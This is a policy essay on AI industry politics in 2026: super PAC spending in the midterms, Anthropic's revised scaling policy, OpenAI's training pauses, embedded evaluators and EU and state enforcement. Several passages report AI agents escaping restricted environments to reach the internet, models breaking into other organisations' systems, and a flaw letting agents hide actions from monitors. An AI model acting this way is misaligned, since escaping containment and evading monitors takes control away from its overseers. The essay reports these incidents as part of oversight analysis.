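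Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, a success rate of 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First. One of the uncalled races was in Mississippi, where the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has since lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). Leading the Future can therefore have no more than 42 winners.

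A success rate is weak evidence of influence, because a network can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. For example, if 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97.5 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, the network could expect 39 + 4 = 43 winners, or about 90 per cent, even if it didn't influence any votes.

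If each of Public First's 17 candidates had an even chance of winning without its money, and the money raised that chance by 10 percentage points, the network could expect about 10 winners instead of 8.5. That would be real influence, despite the lower success rate. But without the money, at least 10 of the 17 would still win about 31 per cent of the time, so the network's 17 races are too small a sample to separate influence from luck.

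Public First's record shows how much the type of race matters. By the end of June it had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won, according to the CNBC article. Its win rate fell to 59 per cent after the general election, in which several of the Republicans it supported lost. Some of its earlier victories may still have depended on its help. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary after receiving support from a Public First super PAC, which spent more than $1.6 million on her behalf, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

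Both networks put most of their money into primaries. Sledge compared federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that AI super PACs had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. His figures, published on 29 October, exclude the final few days of spending, but Stan reports that Leading the Future's general-election money still went mostly to safe seats.

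Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. That explanation fits the timing, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the elections ended. But the networks also had good reasons to prefer primaries. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and many of its voters know little about the candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future considered its money more effective at that stage.

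Spending on a candidate who will win anyway isn't necessarily wasted. Kalla and Broockman's experiment showed that donors get better access to senior policymakers, and a legislator may remember who helped. A network that mainly wants to stop bills can get some value from a friendly hearing with dozens of legislators, even if its spending didn't decide any of their elections.

### The Senate race in South Carolina

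Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living. Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

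News reports put the AI industry's support for her at between $2 million and $4.8 million. The lowest figure covers only American Mission, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* shows. The highest also includes Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. Bloomberg reported "more than $4.1 million" and Newsweek $4.5 million, probably because the reporters used filings from different dates. The best estimate for the two super PACs together is $4.8 million.

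The network had not expected such a risky contest. In September it announced $2 million to support Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, states that normally elect Republicans easily. Democrats won two of the four seats.

### What voters think about AI

Americans had become wary of AI well before the election. In a March 2026 NBC poll, 57 per cent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected it to do society more harm than good. Seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

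It is harder to tell how many votes these opinions changed. In the exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their choice. Yet when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Hugging Face breach and much of the campaign came after the Blue Rose survey. The questions also differed, and a voter who cares most about prices can still call several other issues, including AI, major factors.

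Newsweek scored every member of Congress on their AI record, from sceptic to booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Showing that voters punished them for supporting AI would require a comparison with Republicans in similar districts who kept their seats. If most of those were also boosters, the losers' records on AI would explain very little. Republicans in Congress are on average much keener on data centres than Democrats are, so any election that goes badly for Republicans will remove many supporters of data centres.

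### Failure, deterrence or a bad year for Republicans

The simplest conclusion is that the industry's money failed. Leading the Future lost its riskiest bets, and two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Some of the politicians Leading the Future paid to elect don't share its aims. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

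Fairshake's method was also less suited to AI than to crypto. Few voters in 2024 had strong feelings about stablecoins, so a legislator could please the crypto industry without losing many votes. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress now fear voters on AI more than the industry's spending. Even Fairshake struggled in 2026. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that it spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and that he won.

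The money may also have influenced legislators it never targeted. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, calls it an attempt to intimidate them.

An invented case shows how one attack could influence many people. A legislator expects sponsoring an AI safety bill to raise her chance of re-election by 1 percentage point, and an attack by a super PAC to lower it by 15. If she thinks there is a one in 30 chance of being attacked, the expected loss is 0.5 points, so she sponsors the bill. If a well-publicised attack on a colleague makes her think the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 1.5 points, so she drops it. Election results would not show this effect, because nobody would need to defeat her. The attack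 on her colleague could instead encourage her to sponsor the bill if she concluded from Bores's campaign that being attacked brings publicity and wealthy supporters.

Legislators have not acted as if the spending scared them. After Bores's defeat, members of both parties proposed federal bills that went further than his state law, and Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary in Utah while openly criticising AI super PACs. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, had Public First's support, which may have made her less afraid of an attack. The breach at Hugging Face also gave legislators a new reason to act, so the spending may still have had a deterrent effect that public alarm outweighed.

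National politics explains the November losses better than anything the AI networks did. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, spent more than $558 million and lost its five main races. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million to little effect. Given how little those sums achieved, a few million dollars from an AI super PAC could hardly have saved Graham, whatever voters thought of data centres.

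Stan also reports that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. If the candidates' views on AI had decided these races, those who favoured safeguards should have done noticeably better. The general election is therefore weak evidence both for the industry's claim that its money buys allies and for Public First's claim to have dealt the industry "a crushing blow". The primaries are better evidence, because candidates of the same party faced the same national mood, but only a few of these contests were mainly about AI.

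Leading the Future's remaining influence will depend on how the winning candidates it backed vote in Congress. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stresses innovation and competitiveness. Either man might have taken the same position without the money. A fairer test would compare such members' votes on pre-emption with those of colleagues from similar districts where the network spent nothing.

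### Hidden donors and a developer's money

Public First has been less open than its rival about who pays for its campaigns. A super PAC must name its donors, but Public First Action is a non-profit and does not have to. When it gives to a super PAC, the public sees only the non-profit's name. In spring 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached super PACs from anonymous donors in this way. July filings showed that the non-profit had given nearly $10 million to a super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

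Public First Action's secrecy about its donors looks bad because the group lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. The group said its policy is not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the network's super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common in Washington, and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics show why a donor might prefer to stay anonymous. But neither answer will reassure legislators who already suspect that a hidden network is behind AI safety.

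Leading the Future named the donors to its super PACs, but it also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Anthropic stipulated that nobody could use its $20 million to influence federal elections, but the donation could still free other money for that purpose. If a non-profit had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, a company's gift of $20 million for education alone would let it spend the other donors' money on elections. The restriction would be fully effective only if the non-profit would not otherwise have done the education work.

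As a frontier developer, Anthropic would have to obey many of the rules that Public First wants, though its support for them may still be sincere. Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. He represents technology companies, several of which opposed those laws from the start, so some organised opposition was likely whatever Anthropic did.

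The money makes it easy for opponents to describe a campaign for regulation as a quarrel between two companies, and Lasher showed that a candidate can win applause by rejecting both. A candidate who accepts Public First's help should therefore be ready to name a rule she supports that Anthropic would rather avoid.

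## Changing company conduct without a law

Electing sympathetic legislators takes years, and they may still not pass a law. People who want a safeguard sooner can ask a company to adopt it voluntarily. AI companies have made many voluntary commitments, and some have changed their practices as a result. But a company can usually withdraw a commitment as easily as it made it, and is more tempted to do so when keeping it becomes expensive.

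### How outsiders and staff obtain promises

People outside the AI companies helped create the most widely copied commitment in AI safety. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on a framework that requires a developer whose model has a given dangerous capability to have specific protections in place before continuing. Anthropic adopted the idea that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI. Legislators in California and New York then drew on these frameworks for their laws.

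An outsider who drafts a workable commitment makes it easier for a company to agree to it. Once one company has agreed, its rivals look careless if they refuse. Governments can also get commitments from several companies at once, as the White House did in 2023 and governments did at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

Employees have a different kind of leverage, because developers compete to hire them. OpenAI's president cancelled his second donation to Leading the Future after staff protested. Staff can also use promises the company has already made. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, describes how its policy helped people there protect models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply, and others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. These people worked in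 departments with different priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal and one officer to coordinate the work. When somebody wanted to loosen a protection, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models so well without a policy of this kind. He helped invent such policies, so he has a reason to think well of them. But his account gives outsiders a good reason to ask for written promises even from a company that already means well.

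### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and publish what their models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

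The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The team then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator they showed it had met.

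OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 54 per cent in the published paper, although the abstract on the journal's website gives 52 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned points for it, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

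A zero means the team found no published evidence. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. A company could also earn the point by describing excellent security that its staff ignore. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Several of the companies also develop few models of their own, and Apple had signed only about five months before the search ended.

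The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published reports on them even if the White House had never asked. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the arrangement was flawed because nobody had set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

Asking companies can fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed developers about their safety practices. OpenAI answered that the American and British AI safety institutes and several independent organisations had tested its models, and that outside testers had received early and final versions of its o3 model. This answer is more specific than a general promise to test, but it is still the company's own account. To check it, someone would have to ask the testers how much time they had and what they were allowed to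 publish.

### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stronger protections as models' capabilities became more dangerous. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to provide those protections. The original policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

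The second version, in October 2024, contained a broader exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The promise to pause therefore depended on rivals' behaviour more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

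The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the main changes.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses training or delays release, with exceptions | No general promise to pause |
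| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop state hackers | Required at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Protections tied to each capability level | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report of this kind | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

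Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model capable enough to compress two years of past AI progress into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it either has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will also delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

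Neither condition applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. For now these promises are unlikely to stop much, though they could matter if one developer gained a long lead or if inspections let companies see one another's precautions.

The new policy also drops an earlier threshold. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would show that it had reduced risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only the later threshold, which a model must be more capable to reach.

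Some useful promises remain in Anthropic's policy. Staff can report breaches anonymously and will see unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic also promises not to return to non-disparagement agreements that silence safety concerns. About once a year, an outside organisation will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its safety decisions were good.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

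Anthropic described a collective action problem like the one the two developers face over their safeguard. It said that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company also had a reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous, since the admission would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Suppose a delay would cost a company $4 billion but prevent $10 billion in losses from accidents and lawsuits if the model really was dangerous. Declaring the model dangerous would then make financial sense only if the company thought the danger was more than 40 per cent likely. If the declaration instead required only $500 million of effective filters, it would make financial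 sense at any probability above 5 per cent. Attaching a very expensive consequence to a warning can therefore delay the warning.

That is a good reason not to let a company decide when its own penalty applies, but not necessarily a reason to remove the penalty. An outside body could decide when a model has crossed a threshold, much as a building inspector decides whether a building is safe to occupy. Anthropic agrees that outsiders should eventually do this for the whole industry, but no outside body had the authority to do so in February 2026.

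Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues that Anthropic couldn't have met the old policy's later requirements in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from the best state-backed hackers by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

Experience has also made Karnofsky doubt that there is a clear point at which models become dangerous. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, and after a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped on such evidence would probably not persuade others to stop. Karnofsky thinks a lone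 pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help rivals raise money and recruit. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals because he thinks staff will work hard to meet them and the company will be more honest about its progress.

Karnofsky does not rule out a pause, and has written a private document on when one might be right, but outsiders can't hold the company to a document they haven't seen. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a stake in the company, but his argument about hackers doesn't depend on trusting him, since anyone can compare the security the old policy required with what companies can achieve. His prediction of how politicians would react to a pause is harder to check. Some critics answer that companies help determine what politicians consider possible, and that Anthropic could have argued for a pause much more loudly.

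### The people who had believed it

The change angered people who had heard Anthropic staff describe the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since explained that he meant the conditions were clearly stated, not that Anthropic would never change them.

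Karnofsky regrets that the original policy so strongly suggested a unilateral commitment. He accepts that the complaints probably have some truth, but he was surprised at how few people could say exactly who had promised what. Habryka's account and the written exchange provide part of an answer. Most readers would have taken the 2023 wording as a promise to pause. Anthropic benefited from that reading because it reassured people who might otherwise have refused to work there or criticised people who did work there.

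Not all of the angriest critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company to answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz thought it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to ignore it later. He expects the change to make cooperation harder among companies and with governments, because a company that has seen one commitment lapse has less reason to risk its own money on the next.

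Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the company was not weakening any protection then in use. They thought the Risk Reports would give outsiders valuable information, particularly about models a developer uses internally before release. But Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They suggested promises it could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing especially capable models. They also argued that a company which believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation. Nine months after the revision, Amodei asked Congress for a power to halt dangerous models.

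California's SB 53 may also have influenced the revision, because it had taken effect the month before and enforceable promises give a company a reason to promise less. That incentive is the drawback of Dickens's proposal. There is no evidence that the law caused the change, and Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties. But a law that makes promises enforceable should include a minimum standard, so that a company can't comply by promising very little.

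### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 although no law required it. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. The written framework therefore seems to have had some influence on what the company did.

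OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

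These pauses show that a leading developer can stop without waiting for its rivals to agree. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would keep a promise like Anthropic's. The September pause was short and ended once OpenAI had made repairs it could carry out itself. Those repairs also protected OpenAI, which had already warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and might have been held responsible for another attack. Under Anthropic's old policy, a pause could have lasted until somebody solved a security problem, which might have taken years.

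Mowshowitz had argued in the spring that a company is more likely to take a stand against its own interests now than to keep a promise to do so later. The OpenAI pauses fit his view, since executives acted under public pressure on an accident they had just seen, and could decide for themselves when the danger had passed. Outsiders couldn't fully check that decision. METR and Redwood Research later reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

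### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to check such claims is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier developer, as Amodei proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this the key step for checking any agreement to slow down, because developers would otherwise have to take one another's word. Anthropic promised to start without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

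Anthropic kept much of its promise within five weeks. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined confidential details, and METR may publicly object to a removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

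Anthropic did much more in this case than its written policy required. Version 3.0 makes outside review of a Risk Report compulsory only if the report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reading the policy alone would therefore have given too pessimistic a picture of the company's conduct.

OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can choose what to investigate within it. In *OpenAI Somewhat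 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks even Anthropic's arrangement is inadequate. METR has few staff, and it admits that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its building also houses some of the companies' employees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR takes no payment for its assessments (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), but it depends on companies for access and for free use of their models.

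As Gyges points out, METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but it can make bad conduct harder to hide. It also has more freedom to publish than before. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. A good test of the new arrangement will be whether METR publishes something that embarrasses Anthropic and keeps its access.

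### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will then test the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes these measures as additions to any precautions a company already takes.

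Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company's board committee "will aim" to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

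After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended making promises specific, fitting them to each company's business, and letting the public verify them. The accord is more specific than its predecessor, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies will write their own minimum standards, and a developer of frontier models has the same duties as Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Under the published terms, the audits go to a board committee and the company does not have to release them, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

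The table shows where the main promises stood in early December 2026.

| Promise | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Still stand, but with no official monitoring |
| Pause if protections fall behind, 2023 | Anthropic | Replaced by version 3.0 |
| Keep existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic | Version 3.0 repeats the promise |
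| Employee-like access for evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic | METR has it, with some limits |
| The same access, September 2026 | OpenAI | Four narrower agreements |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | First deadlines are on 31 December |

### Why some promises last

Much of the difference comes from how much the company had to give up. Anthropic kept protections that it had already paid for and dropped those that might have stopped it from building new models. OpenAI could manage an 11-day pause, but it reportedly didn't give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Advocates should therefore ask what a company will have to give up when it has to act on a promise, since it gives up almost nothing at the time it makes a promise about a distant danger.

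How easily outsiders can check whether a company is keeping a promise also matters. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily measure how much computing power the superalignment team received, whereas people would soon notice if METR's staff lost their desks at Anthropic. But a company can keep a visible promise and still achieve little, for instance by hiring an auditor and giving it poor access.

A company's rivals can strengthen its promise or give it an excuse to abandon it. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators, and a dozen companies now have safety frameworks. Williams and Freund worry that some of these companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its Risk Reports. An outsider can make this less likely by asking several companies for the same promise at once and publishing which ones agree.

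Breaking a voluntary promise can expose a company to legal action. For example, a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use could be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, and should report around the start of February 2027. The risk of legal action gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to replace firm promises with goals.

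Customers can turn a promise into a legal duty by writing it into a contract. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to report security incidents within three days, and to let the bank leave without penalty if the developer fails to do so. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that refuses an outside audit. Customers and insurers will care most about losses they might have to pay for, so neither can be relied on to prevent harm to people outside the contract. Customers can also weaken a safeguard by asking for exemptions, as some of Anthropic's did when its filters blocked harmless requests.

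A company could make its promises more dependable, with little burden to itself, by agreeing to give notice before changing them. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish any revision by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a promise has been dropped until it no longer applies. Ninety days' notice would give staff, customers and legislators time to object while the company could still reconsider.

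## Enforcing a rule, and judging whether a campaign mattered

A company can't withdraw from a law the way it can from a promise, but somebody still has to check whether it obeys. Enforcement takes staff, access to the company and a willingness to punish, and legislators who vote for a rule don't always fund it. Advocates who move on once a bill passes may leave behind a rule that changes very little. Their donors also need to know whether the bill would have passed without the campaign.

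### What the European Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand information and, since 2 August 2026, evaluate a model itself, order the company to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can fine a company for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can lodge complaints. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

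The office sent its first formal requests in late August. In some, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both had voluntarily given the office documents, but it considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. All the leading companies answered the August requests. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred,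 which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

The Commission may not have the legal power to act on the answers. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing, and both companies' incidents began in tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court agreed with the lawyers, the office could do little about an escape until the company released the model.

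The formal steps reported by early December were all requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said enforcement always starts that way and that investigations could follow. Critics want her to move faster. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Three non-profits asked EU leaders in an open letter to follow the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

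Four months is little time to build a case that will survive in court. The Commission also has a political reason to be cautious. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### What the American states can do

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The reports are confidential, and the agency's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported.

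California's SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore obey the law without reporting an event that caused alarm on two continents.

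New York's attorney general can't enforce the RAISE Act until its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The new office in the state's financial regulator will then assess developers and publish yearly reports. The main duties of Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were already investigating the summer's incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), which doesn't identify the states or the laws involved.

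California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes, so the fine matters mainly for the bad publicity. The European maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, which would be $600 million for the same company. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of paying that, the expected fine would be $60 million, and breaking a rule that costs $100 million to obey would still be profitable. Hiring investigators who raise the chance to one in five would increase the expected fine to $120 million, making it cheaper to obey the rule without any change in the law.

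### Too few people and second-hand information

The AI Office has 145 staff, according to a Commission official who spoke to Soares. Its AI safety team has 38 and its regulation and compliance team 34. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the extra posts as already settled. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people, and that rigid EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

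Recruitment was a problem even at the top. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The official who took over in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety. He may still do the job well, since enforcing a law also requires knowing how the Commission works.

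A regulator with few experts has to rely on what companies choose to tell it. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies must report serious ones. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A bigger fine for concealment would not get companies to report incidents they haven't noticed.

Enforcing a rule depends less on whether a company is honest than on whether anyone can check what it says. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel, describes two ways a company can mislead a regulator without lying. It can send more technical material than the staff can read, or only the evidence that favours it. The brief cites the American aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify much of its own work and missed serious faults in the 737 MAX.

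The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These should reduce its reliance on companies' own results, though it will still need their cooperation to get the models and to learn how people use them. The open letter to EU leaders calls for a way to verify how much computing power companies use, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

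### When regulators and companies exchange staff

Hiring from AI companies is the quickest way for a regulator to get expertise. It is also risky, because a former employee may still own shares, trust old colleagues too readily or hope to return. Officials who have never worked in the industry may hope for a job there too.

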